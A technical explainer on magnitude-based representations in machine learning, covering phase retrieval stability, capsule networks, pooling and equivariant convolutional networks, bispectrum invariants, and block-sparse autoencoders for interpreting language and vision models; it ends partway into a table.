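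Gabor filters fade gradually, so a filter halfway between the bars responds slightly to both. If each bar is four standard deviations from the center of the filter's window, the window reduces its contribution to about 0.03% of the peak. The two contributions add or cancel depending on the bars' relative contrast, and the difference is at most about 0.07% of the peak response. The magnitudes may therefore determine the image in theory, but a little noise hides the relative sign of its parts. Bandeira and colleagues, who credit Irène Waldspurger with the idea, prove a version of this for a family of local filters.

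Wavelet magnitudes can also determine a signal uniquely without determining it stably. If the wavelets' frequency bands don't overlap, each band is a separate Fourier problem, and the magnitudes don't determine the signal. Mallat and Waldspurger studied Cauchy wavelets, whose bands overlap, and proved that the magnitudes at two scales determine a signal's positive frequencies up to one overall phase. But two signals can be far apart and still have almost the same magnitudes. Mallat and Waldspurger constructed such pairs by multiplying one signal's wavelet outputs by a phase that varies slowly in time and frequency, then finding a real signal whose outputs are close to the result.

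In one example in *Phase retrieval for wavelet transforms* (2015), the magnitudes of two signals' wavelet outputs differed by only 0.3%, although the signals differed much more. Such close matches are more common when many of the outputs are small, because the phase can then change quickly where the magnitude is close to zero. They may matter little for sound, because losing the phases doesn't seem to remove anything people can hear.

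Stability therefore depends partly on the signal. *Stable Phase Retrieval from Locally Stable and Conditionally Connected Measurements* (2020) uses the Cheeger constant to measure how well connected a signal's magnitudes are. The constant is small when weak responses separate groups of strong ones, as with the two bars. If an edge runs from one bar to the other, overlapping filters along the edge link the signs of the bars' responses.

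*Phase retrieval in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces* (2016) proves that recovery is never uniformly stable for signals with infinitely many dimensions, such as continuous sounds, even when recovery is unique. For the magnitudes of Gabor filters, *Cheeger's Constant for the Gabor Transform and Ripples* (2025) shows that arbitrarily near any signal there is one at which recovery is locally stable and another at which it isn't.

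### The same unit in two systems

How much information is lost by keeping only a projection's norm depends on which other norms are available. The norms from the orthogonal subspaces in independent subspace analysis leave most of a 160-dimensional input undetermined. Norms from 319 generic four-dimensional subspaces of the same space would determine every input up to its sign, though recovery could be extremely sensitive to noise. With 640 subspaces, recovery would probably be much more stable. Each unit would do the same calculation in all three systems, but only in the last two would the other norms help recover the direction of its projection.

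## Should a representation discard pose or keep it?

Even if a set of norms determines an input, the next layer of a network may not be able to recover the directions, because doing so can take many steps and very precise measurements. In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) argue that a network should calculate pose explicitly and pass it on. They grant that pooling handles changes in viewpoint much better than doing nothing. But after several rounds of pooling, the outputs give only rough positions for a nose and a mouth, and identifying a person's face requires the exact spatial relations between them.

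### Predicting a face from its parts

Hinton and colleagues propose building networks from capsules. A capsule is a group of units that outputs the probability that some part is present, along with the part's pose. The probability should be invariant to small changes in viewpoint, and the pose should be equivariant.

A network can then recognize a whole by checking whether its parts predict the same position for it. Suppose that in an upright face the nose is at the center and the mouth is 2 units below it. An upright mouth at (10, 4) predicts a face centered at (10, 6), and so does a nose at (10, 6). A nose at (14, 6) predicts a different center, so it can't belong to the same face. The prediction also depends on orientation. If the mouth is turned a quarter turn counterclockwise, it predicts a face centered to its left, at (8, 4).

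In general the pose is a matrix, and the prediction is this matrix multiplied by another that describes where the part belongs in the whole. The second matrix is the same from every viewpoint, so what the network learns from one viewpoint should carry over to others.

To learn the lowest layer of capsules, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to redraw handwritten digits in a shifted position, given the original image and the size of the shift. Each of 30 capsules calculated a probability and two coordinates. The network added the shift to the coordinates, and each capsule then drew its part of the picture. This works only if the coordinates follow the part's position, and after training they did. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn pose this way, but it didn't test whether pose improves recognition.

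### Length for presence, direction for pose

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, combine the two outputs in one vector, whose length is the probability that the part is present and whose direction describes its pose. If $s$ is a capsule's total input, its output is

$$v = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}.$$

This keeps the direction and brings the length below 1. An input of length 5 gives an output of length 0.96, and an input of length 0.5 gives 0.2.

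A procedure called routing determines how much each capsule contributes to each capsule in the next layer:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its output by a learned matrix to predict the output of each higher capsule. At first it gives all the higher capsules equal weight.
2. Each higher capsule adds up the weighted predictions and applies the formula above.
3. The network adds the dot product of each prediction and the resulting output to a score for that pair of capsules, and converts the scores into new weights.
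4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for three rounds in total.

Suppose a mouth and a nose both predict (1, 0) for a face capsule, but predict (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for a house capsule. In the first round, the face capsule's output has length 0.50, and the predictions for the house cancel. Over the next two rounds, the weights for the face rise from 0.50 to 0.62 and then 0.75, which lengthens its output to 0.61 and then 0.69. The house capsule's output stays at zero. Max pooling can't use this agreement, because it selects the strongest input regardless of pose.

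Sabour and colleagues compared their network, CapsNet, with convolutional networks on handwritten digits.

| Test | Convolutional network, error | CapsNet, error |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Two heavily overlapping digits | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Digits with unfamiliar distortions | 34% | 21% |

Increasing the rounds of routing from one to three reduced the error on overlapping digits from 7.5% to 5.2%. On single digits, extra rounds helped only when Sabour and colleagues also trained the network to redraw the digit from its capsule. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks together had an error of 10.6%, only about as good as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blame the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in the image.

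Hinton and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix capsules with EM routing*, returned to a separate unit for presence and used a 4-by-4 matrix for pose. All of these designs assume that a capsule's region contains at most one instance of its part. Two mouths in the same region would have to share one pose, which Hinton and colleagues acknowledge is a serious weakness.

### How capsule networks performed

If a capsule's length represents whether an entity is present, then distorting an image slightly should change only the capsule's direction. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, as part of a study of 121 network designs. They found that the correlation between capsule lengths before and after a transformation fell as the transformation got stronger. These networks had failed to learn an invariance like the one a quadrature pair has by its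 geometry, which makes its norm insensitive to phase.

The routing also depended very little on the image. In the middle layers of one network, each capsule effectively sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it, whatever the input. Many capsules had lengths near zero for every image. These made up 63% of the fourth layer and up to 84% in other designs. Mitterreiter and colleagues explain that the updates to a capsule's weights shrink with its length, and the training signal for the capsule shrinks with its weights, so a capsule whose length and weights are both small does not recover. Networks that gave every connection equal weight were more accurate than networks with routing.

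Capsules also did poorly on larger tasks. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that the best capsule model had labeled 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 91% for the best transformers and 90% for convolutional networks. Routing needs far more memory than self-attention in transformers.

Levi and van der Wilk (2025) write in *SynDaCaTE* that researchers had mostly moved on from capsules by 2025. They generated images of characters made from lines, so they knew the exact pose of every part. CapsNet needed more training images than a small convolutional network. But when both networks received features from a third network that had learned to find the parts, they learned from fewer examples and did about equally well. CapsNet's main problem was therefore finding the parts.

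Levi and van der Wilk also trained several models to predict the characters directly from the poses of the lines. A transformer with at least two layers of self-attention had less than a tenth of the error of the other models, though none of them used capsule routing. The results support the original argument's claim that explicit information about parts is useful, but there is little evidence for its claim that routing is the best way to use that information.

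Work on capsules continues. *MSPCaps* (2025) replaces repeated routing with a single step and reports the best results among capsule networks. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) lists the computation needed for repeated routing as an obstacle to using capsules on larger, more realistic datasets. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes routing information as becoming noisy as it passes through the layers, and proposes storing the hierarchy of parts and wholes outside the network.

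### Does pooling really lose position?

A single pool loses a feature's position within its region, but several overlapping pools can retain it. Suppose pools 10 pixels wide start every 5 pixels. A feature at pixel 7 activates the pools for pixels 0–10 and 5–15 but not the one for 10–20, so it must be between 5 and 10. If each pool responds most strongly at its center, the relative strengths of the responses narrow down the position further. The pools can also represent two distant copies of the same feature, which a single capsule covering both can't do.

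Hinton and colleagues discuss this kind of code but consider explicit coordinates much more efficient. A grid with ten steps each for horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and size would need 10,000 units, whereas a capsule needs four numbers and a probability. For position alone, however, overlapping pools may be good enough.

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested whether pooling determines how a trained network responds to small distortions. They warped photographs by moving a grid of points up to 10 pixels and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable than networks without it. Training made the pooling networks more sensitive to distortion and the others more stable, so the two kinds ended up nearly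 equally stable.

The networks' stability seems to depend on how smooth their filters are. A smooth filter gives similar outputs when a feature moves slightly, much like a sharper filter followed by local averaging. On artificial tasks that required tolerance of larger distortions, the networks learned smoother filters. A network without pooling layers may therefore still discard pose, and one with them can become more sensitive to pose as training continues.

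Networks can also lose precise pose without becoming invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel could change a network's top prediction nearly 30% of the time. For VGG16 and ResNet-50, the rate was 5% to 14% with crops like those used in training, and 11% to 29% with small pictures on a black background.

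The cause is subsampling, which keeps outputs at only some positions. Blurring first helps, as Simoncelli and colleagues' work on shiftable filters would suggest, but a threshold can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss give this example of a feature at two neighboring positions:

| Position of the feature | At the start | After blurring | Keeping every second value | Setting values below 5 to zero |
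|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 (sum 1) | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 (sum 16) | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) |
| One place to the left | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 (sum 1) | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 (sum 16) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

The shift doesn't affect the sum until the last step. In real networks, blurring before subsampling still left about a 15% chance that the answer would change when the pictures were a different size from those in training. A small network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as one with subsampling, but this approach takes a lot of computation for large images. These results come from networks designed in the mid-2010s, so they may not apply to current vision models.

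### Staying equivariant until the last layer

Taco Cohen and Max Welling proposed a compromise in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016). Their networks apply each filter at several orientations as well as at every position. Suppose a filter's outputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 5, 1, 0 and 2. Rotating the image by 90 degrees changes them to 2, 5, 1 and 0, the same numbers shifted by one place. Every layer preserves this relationship, as in steerable networks, and only the last step takes the maximum, which is 5 in both cases. The middle layers can therefore detect a nose and a mouth that are turned the same way, even though the final output doesn't depend on their shared orientation.

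On CIFAR-10, building rotations and reflections into a 44-layer network reduced the error from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce those figures but found a similar improvement, from 13.10% to 8.06%. When training included flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, the gap was smaller, 7.66% against 5.78%.

The main alternative to building in a symmetry is to train on transformed copies of the data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches using transformers that model interactions between rigid objects. Equivariant models learned from fewer examples, but ordinary models could catch up if they trained on transformed copies for long enough. The equivariant models did better at every compute budget tested. This is good evidence that built-in symmetry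 can still help larger models, at least when the problem's symmetries are exact.

### Removing only the overall rotation

The final maximum can still discard too much information. The outputs 5, 1, 0, 2 and 5, 2, 0, 1 have the same maximum, but no rotation turns one list into the other. A complete invariant gives the same result for two inputs only if one is a transformed version of the other.

Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace the maximum with the triple correlation. For a filter's outputs $\Theta_i$ at evenly spaced orientations, it is

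$$T(j,k) = \sum_i \Theta_i\,\Theta_{i+j}\,\Theta_{i+k},$$

where the positions wrap around. The table includes one of these sums, $T(0,1)$, which multiplies the square of each output by the next output.

| Outputs | Maximum | Sum of squares | Sum of products of neighbors | $T(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0, 2 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 2, 5, 1, 0 (rotated) | 5 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 5, 0, 2, 1 (rearranged) | 5 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
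| 5, 2, 0, 1 (mirror image) | 5 | 30 | 15 | 55 |

Sums of products of two outputs contain the same information as the separate norms of the angular frequencies. They detect the rearrangement, but distinguishing the mirror image from the original requires a product of three outputs.

The bispectrum contains the same information as the triple correlation, expressed as products like $z_1^2\,\overline{z_2}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the pattern's frequency-1 and frequency-2 components. The angle of this product stays the same when the pattern rotates. If $z_1$ has an angle of 30° and $z_2$ has an angle of 100°, the product's angle is 2 × 30° − 100° = −40°.

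This angle and the two norms are enough to rebuild the pattern. Since the overall rotation is unknown, we can set the angle of $z_1$ to 0°. The angle of $z_2$ is then 40°, which gives the original pattern turned back by 30°. With more frequencies, the product $z_1 z_2\,\overline{z_3}$ gives the angle of $z_3$, and so on for higher frequencies. This method fails if $z_1$ is zero, because the later angles are computed from its angle. For a pattern on a circle with only frequencies 2 and 3, even the full bispectrum does not determine their relative angle. Exact zeros are unlikely in noisy data, but a very small component could make the later angles unreliable.

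Most of the bispectrum is redundant because each new frequency needs only one product. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues, 2024) keeps a small set of products and proves that this set is complete for several groups. The proof requires every frequency component to be nonzero or, for groups where the components are matrices, invertible. The table lists the resources required per filter for a group of $n$ rotations.

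| Method | Outputs for 8 rotations | Outputs for 128 rotations | Computation grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | $n$ |
| Selective bispectrum | 8 | 128 | $n\log n$ |
| Triple correlation | 36 | 8,256 | $n^3$ |

The counts for the triple correlation use only the fact that $T(j,k) = T(k,j)$. Further symmetries can reduce them.

Sanborn and Miolane improved accuracy on rotated digits and 3D objects by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points by replacing the maximum with the triple correlation. They also searched for images that gave the same internal representation as each of 100 digits. Using the triple correlation, they found only rotated or reflected copies of the digit, as the theory predicts, but using the maximum, they found meaningless images for every digit.

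The advantage depends on how many filters the network has, as the accuracies reported by Mataigne and colleagues show.

| Task | Filters | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated and reflected digits | 4 | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| Rotated digits | 24 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Rotated letters | 24 | 76% | 77% | 80% |

With enough filters, the maxima together seem to keep most of the information a classifier needs, which supports the argument for overlapping pools. The triple correlation often does slightly better than the selective bispectrum, even though both are complete. Mataigne and colleagues suggest that the triple correlation's redundancy makes the information easier for the next layers to use.

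These invariants are complete only for each filter separately. If one filter detects noses and another detects mouths, rotating one filter's outputs without the other's leaves all the invariants unchanged. An earlier layer still has to combine the two if the relative orientation of nose and mouth matters.

Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues (2026), in *bispectrum*, tested a representation that keeps only norms. They projected handwritten digits onto a sphere and described each image with 256 coordinates, grouped into 16 subspaces that rotations do not mix. A classifier given only the subspace norms was 77.7% accurate on rotated digits, and making it 48 times larger raised this to 80.1%. Accuracy was 95.8% with 380 numbers that include the relations between subspaces. The low score therefore came mostly from the missing information, not from the classifier's size.

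### Which tasks need pose?

An invariant that takes little compute is reasonable when the answer doesn't depend on pose and the network has many filters. When Mathe and colleagues compared methods for detecting cancer in tissue samples, the maximum, the norm and the bispectrum all did about equally well. On 3D scans of organs, the bispectrum was right 78.5% of the time and the maximum 73.6%. They speculate that the maximum did worse on the organs because it discards more there, keeping one value out of 24 instead of one out of 8 for the tissue samples. The bispectrum's advantage disappeared with 250 or fewer training scans, so a complete invariant isn't necessarily better for a small dataset.

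If shape depends on how parts fit together, the middle layers need the parts' relative poses, but the final output may not need the overall pose. An equivariant network suits this case. A complete invariant at the end is most useful when there are few filters or when the relative angles within one filter's outputs distinguish the classes. If the task is to locate an object or guide a robot's gripper, the output must include pose.

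Sometimes pose is part of an object's identity. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a classifier that ignores all rotations can't reliably distinguish them. In the comparison by Weiler and Cesa, building in four rotations reduced the error on randomly rotated digits by nearly two thirds. On upright digits, the network with built-in rotations had an error of 0.99%, compared with 0.91% for the ordinary network.

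All of these invariants require someone to specify the transformation in advance. When the relevant symmetry is unknown, or several apply at once, Mathe and colleagues recommend training on transformed examples or using a network with flexible symmetry.

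## How do gated subspace latents use the norm?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to split a feature that lies on a curve across many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta whose activations trace curves for things like years, temperatures and colors. They tried to rebuild each curve from as few latents as possible. A curve in a three-dimensional subspace needs only three directions, but the reconstructions kept improving well past that number, because each latent covered only part of a curve and many latents overlapped. For example, some of the latents for years responded to years ending in a particular digit. Individual latents therefore give little idea of the whole feature, so some researchers now use blocks of directions instead.

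### Selecting blocks by their norms

An autoencoder with gated subspace latents divides its coordinates into blocks of equal size. For each activation, it does the following:

1. Multiply the activation by an encoder matrix to get the coordinates for every block.
2. Compute the norm of each block's coordinates.
3. Keep all the coordinates in the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, and set the rest to zero.
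4. Multiply the remaining coordinates by a decoder matrix to rebuild the activation.

Suppose that an activation has six entries, three perpendicular planes A, B and C each cover two of them, and $k$ is 2.

| Block | Coordinates | Norm | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) |
| B | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | (−2, 2) |
| C | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0) |

The decoder returns (3, 4, −2, 2, 0, 0), and the squared error is 6.25, the energy of block C. C has a larger single coordinate than B, but keeping C instead of B would have raised the error to 8. When the blocks are perpendicular, keeping the ones with the largest norms always gives the smallest error.

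If plane A has coordinates (3, 4), an energy unit would output only their norm, 5, or its square, 25. A gated subspace latent uses the norm only to determine whether the block stays on, and passes the coordinates to the decoder. If the coordinates changed to (5, 0), the gate would select the same blocks, but the rebuilt activation would be different.

The gate uses the $L_2$ norm because it is the only $L_p$ norm that doesn't depend on the arbitrary basis inside a block. With any other $L_p$ norm, rotating a block's basis could change which blocks stay on. For example, if the gate ranked blocks by the sum of their absolute coordinates, B at (3, 3.5) would rank above A at (5, 0), with 6.5 against 5. Rotating A's basis by 53 degrees would raise its sum to 7 and put it first, even though the activation and the planes hadn't changed.

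In practice the blocks can't all be perpendicular, because there are more of them than dimensions. Fel and colleagues used between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks for 768-dimensional activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. If another block spanned nearly the same plane as A, its norm would also be close to 5, and it would be chosen instead of B while adding almost nothing. Choosing the largest norms is a fast approximation to finding the best set of overlapping blocks, which is NP-hard in general.

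### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues call their autoencoders block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) and test three versions. The vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately. Its norm is a learned score rather than a true length, because doubling a block's encoder weights and halving its decoder weights doubles the norm without changing what the block adds to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues limit the size of each decoder block to keep the scores comparable. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead multiplies each norm by the size of the block's decoder. It also selects the highest scores across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more blocks than others.

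The Grassmannian version uses the same orthonormal directions for encoding and decoding. A block's norm is the length of the projection, apart from one scale factor shared by all the blocks. Training gradually pushes the directions away from being orthonormal, so the program corrects them every 20 steps.

The group lasso version has no fixed $k$. Each block has a learned threshold $\theta$, and the gate replaces the coordinates $z$ with

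$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z\|}\right) z.$$

With a threshold of 2.5 for every block in the table, C becomes zero, A shrinks to (1.5, 2) and B shrinks to about (−0.23, 0.23). Worrall and colleagues use the same function in their rotation-equivariant networks. Training also penalizes the sum of the norms to keep the number of active blocks low.

Unlike an ordinary SAE, none of the versions sets negative coordinates to zero. Doing so would change (−4, 3) to (0, 3) and leave each plane with only a quarter of its directions.

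### A penalty on rank

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same kind of gate to language models in a method called SASA. They first work out how many ordinary latents a multidimensional feature would need. Suppose a feature fills a circle and the SAE can use only one latent for it at a time. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 16 directions, even if latents can be negative, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. If two latents can be active together, two directions are enough for any accuracy. They prove that for a feature with $d$ dimensions, $m < d$ latents active at a time and a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the number of directions grows at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-m)/m}$.

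The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values, also encourages extra directions. For the projection (3, 4), the penalty is 7 with two perpendicular latents but only 5 with a single latent along (0.6, 0.8). Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a latent can lower the training loss even when the latents already span the plane. Their proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents. A gate based on the norm removes the incentive to add directions.

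SASA also tries to learn how many dimensions each block needs. If $E_g$ and $D_g$ are the encoder and decoder for block $g$, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm of the block's combined map, which is the sum of the factors by which the map stretches its input along its main axes. Penalizing this sum shrinks the factors for axes that contribute little to the reconstruction. On synthetic data with known subspaces, the penalty lowered the average effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a block uses, from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. The penalty therefore removed some of the unneeded dimensions, but blocks matched to one-dimensional features still used about four.

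Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 small, using 4,096 blocks of six coordinates with 20 active blocks per token. They compared it with SAEs that had the same number of directions and 120 active latents. One test measured feature absorption, in which the latents that normally represent a feature are inactive on some inputs and other latents represent it instead. For features such as a word's first letter, full absorption occurred 8.7% of the time with SASA and 21.4% with the best SAE. For families such as weekdays and countries, average absorption was 23.9% with SASA and 46.4% with the best SAE.

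The family test favors SASA somewhat, because it scores a whole block at once but SAE latents individually. With blocks of two coordinates instead of six, SASA's average rose to 43.4%. SASA also rebuilt the activations less accurately than the SAEs. On a scale of next-token prediction where the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%, SASA scored 98.7% and the SAEs 99.6% to 99.7%.

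Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, for a single feature that fills a sphere, the best solution uses one block whose subspace matches the feature's. They don't extend this proof to activations that contain several features.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested that case on synthetic data. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured the share of variance in the feature's contribution that the block could reconstruct ($R^2$). The average $R^2$ was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three BSFs. It was about 0.53 for an SAE, even when they combined as many of its latents as the feature had dimensions. An oracle given the active subspaces scored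 0.99.

They also tested two other methods with multidimensional units. SMixAE scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 when it was changed to allow negative coordinates and select blocks by their norms. A mixture of factor analyzers scored 0.38. It assumes that each activation comes from one region, so it can't represent a sum of four features. Using its subspaces in an additive code raised the score to 0.88.

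These results show that the gate works well when its assumptions hold. The synthetic activations were noiseless sums of low-dimensional shapes, so the scores don't show how well real activations fit this description.

### How many dimensions does a block use?

Reconstruction alone can't determine the best block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct more of the activation. Fel and colleagues therefore estimate how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has four coordinates, an SAE with the same number of directions would have to name 64 latents out of 16,384, which takes about 600 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to describe, but they have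 more coordinates to describe.

On DINOv3, at an $R^2$ of 0.8, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest description with two to four dimensions per block. Classification and segmentation stayed essentially unaffected down to that $R^2$. The vanilla version did best with one to three dimensions, so its advantage over an ordinary SAE was less clear. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow, and they trust the general preference for blocks more than any exact block size.

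A block doesn't have to use all of its coordinates. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measure how many dimensions a block uses with the stable rank, which is 1 if the coordinates vary along a single direction and $b$ if they vary equally along all $b$ directions. For DINOv3, the average over 32,000 concepts settled between two and four, even when each block had 16 coordinates. They suggest that this may be because photographs show a three-dimensional world.

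But the number depends on the measure. The effective rank gives more weight to minor directions, and for 16-coordinate blocks it was about ten in both the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. Most of the variation therefore lies in a few dimensions, but the others carry some too. The stable rank was also higher in the robot networks than in DINOv3.

### Earlier attempts with group SAEs

Josh Engels, lead author of the study that found the weekday circle in GPT-2, had already tried a similar approach with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* (Engels, 2025) describes their SAEs, which had a penalty on the sum of the groups' norms. They first trained groups of two latents on synthetic data made from 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each group found the plane of a real circle, but its two latents pointed in the same direction. This lowers the penalty, because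 splitting an output of 1 into (0.5, 0.5) reduces the norm from 1 to 0.71. An extra penalty on overlap made the latents perpendicular, but several groups still covered each plane.

Some of this duplication was unavoidable because the latents couldn't be negative. Two such latents cover less than half of a plane, so a circle needs at least two groups. Blocks with signed coordinates don't have this limitation.

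On GPT-2, the group SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better than an SAE of an older design, and latents in the same group were often active together. But it still took many latents to cover the weekday and month circles, and versions that kept a fixed number of groups did worse. Engels notes that it is hard to tell whether a group represents one multidimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features. SASA's later results come from the same layer of GPT-2, so blocks can work there, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell which change was responsible.

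### Split and merged features

Features can also split across signed blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer (BSF) on synthetic data much like that of Fel and colleagues, with 256 blocks of three dimensions and four active at a time. The BSF's average $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE, or up to 0.65 after a separate program grouped the SAE's latents by activity. When some features tended to occur together, the BSF still scored 0.77, but the best grouped SAE fell to 0.59. The BSF's score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report, perhaps partly because they chose the best settings for each method.

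Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the training from ten random starting points. To reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, a feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was inherently too complex for one block. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't prevent features from splitting across blocks, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

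Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had divided a feature between them. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature early in training, and their subspaces overlapped for a while before becoming nearly perpendicular. They suspect that each block learns only from the examples on which it is active, which reinforces any small differences between them, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

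When a feature is split across blocks, each block's norm no longer measures only the feature's strength. Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 5, and the circle's plane is split into two perpendicular lines, each in its own block. The norms are 3 and 4 when the projection is (3, 4), but 5 and 0 when it is (5, 0). The feature is equally strong all around the circle, but each norm depends on position, much as a simple cell's response depends on phase.

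Blocks can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found as many as three one-dimensional features in a single block. A large norm then shows that at least one of them is present, but not which ones.

A selection rule called Tournament Top-K is meant to reduce splitting. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps with that of an already selected block by more than 0.1 on the paper's measure. If two blocks share a feature, each sometimes has to represent it alone, so both learn more of it and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the rule permanently favors whichever block it has chosen more often. The comparisons begin only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap briefly early in training and then settle on different features. On the synthetic data with correlated features, the rule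 raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90.

Splitting occurs outside synthetic data too. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found blocks for properties such as color, position and orientation. But most features were split, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Blocks of different sizes

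Merging is partly a result of giving every feature a three-dimensional block, so Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried a mixture of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. In theory, a larger block should need a longer projection to become active. Fel and colleagues derive the gate from a model in which a block is on with probability $\pi$, and its coordinates are then equally likely to be anywhere within a distance $R$ of zero. If the blocks are perpendicular and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most probable explanation includes a block when

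$$\tfrac12\|z\|^2 > \sigma^2\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V_b(R)\right),$$

where $V_b(R)$ is the volume of a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$. With $\pi$ = 1%, $R$ = 10 and $\sigma$ = 1, the norm must exceed 3.9 in one dimension, 4.5 in two and 5.1 in three.

Selecting the largest norms makes no such adjustment. In the experiment, the three-dimensional blocks had larger norms on average and were active most often. Most of the one-dimensional features ended up in these blocks, and the BSF recovered the curved features poorly. The noise floor of a pooled norm rises with the number of dimensions, which would add to this bias toward larger blocks.

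Dividing each norm by $\sqrt{b}$ had the opposite effect and favored one-dimensional blocks, because a feature of length 1 that fits its block perfectly scores 1 in a one-dimensional block but only 0.58 in a three-dimensional one. Subtracting an amount proportional to $b$, which is closer to the theory, also failed, and so did a gate that used thresholds instead of a fixed number of active blocks.

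The formula for the gate is probably only part of the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a BSF with mixed block sizes would have a lower loss than a standard one if every feature were in a suitable block. But features settle into blocks early in training, and moving one later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Sharing blocks between two models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also used blocks in a crosscoder, an autoencoder that represents the activations of two models with one shared set of latents. Both models' decoders must use the same single value from an ordinary latent, but a block has several coordinates, so one decoder can use some of them while the other uses the rest. On synthetic data, a feature found only in model A often shared a block with an unrelated feature found only in model B, in which case the block's norm does not show which model's feature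 is present.

Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer. For DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram used 4,096 shared blocks and another 2,048 reserved for each model. They searched the crosscoder for matches to the blocks of BSFs trained on each model separately. The crosscoder recovered 82% of the DINOv3 blocks but only 53% of the CLIP blocks. Of the recovered DINOv3 blocks, 73% matched blocks reserved for DINOv3, while 62% of the recovered CLIP blocks matched shared ones. CLIP's visual features might be largely a subset of DINOv3's, or just harder to recover.

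## What is missed when a subspace latent is read by its norm?

A gated subspace latent keeps its coordinates, but its norm is easier to rank, plot and describe because it is a single number. The weekday circle in GPT-2 illustrates what the norm leaves out. Engels and colleagues describe the full structure as a cone, because the radius of the circle grows with another coordinate that measures intensity. Suppose a block of this shape has one coordinate shared by all the weekdays and two that place the day on a circle.

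| Input | Shared coordinate | Position on the circle | Norm |
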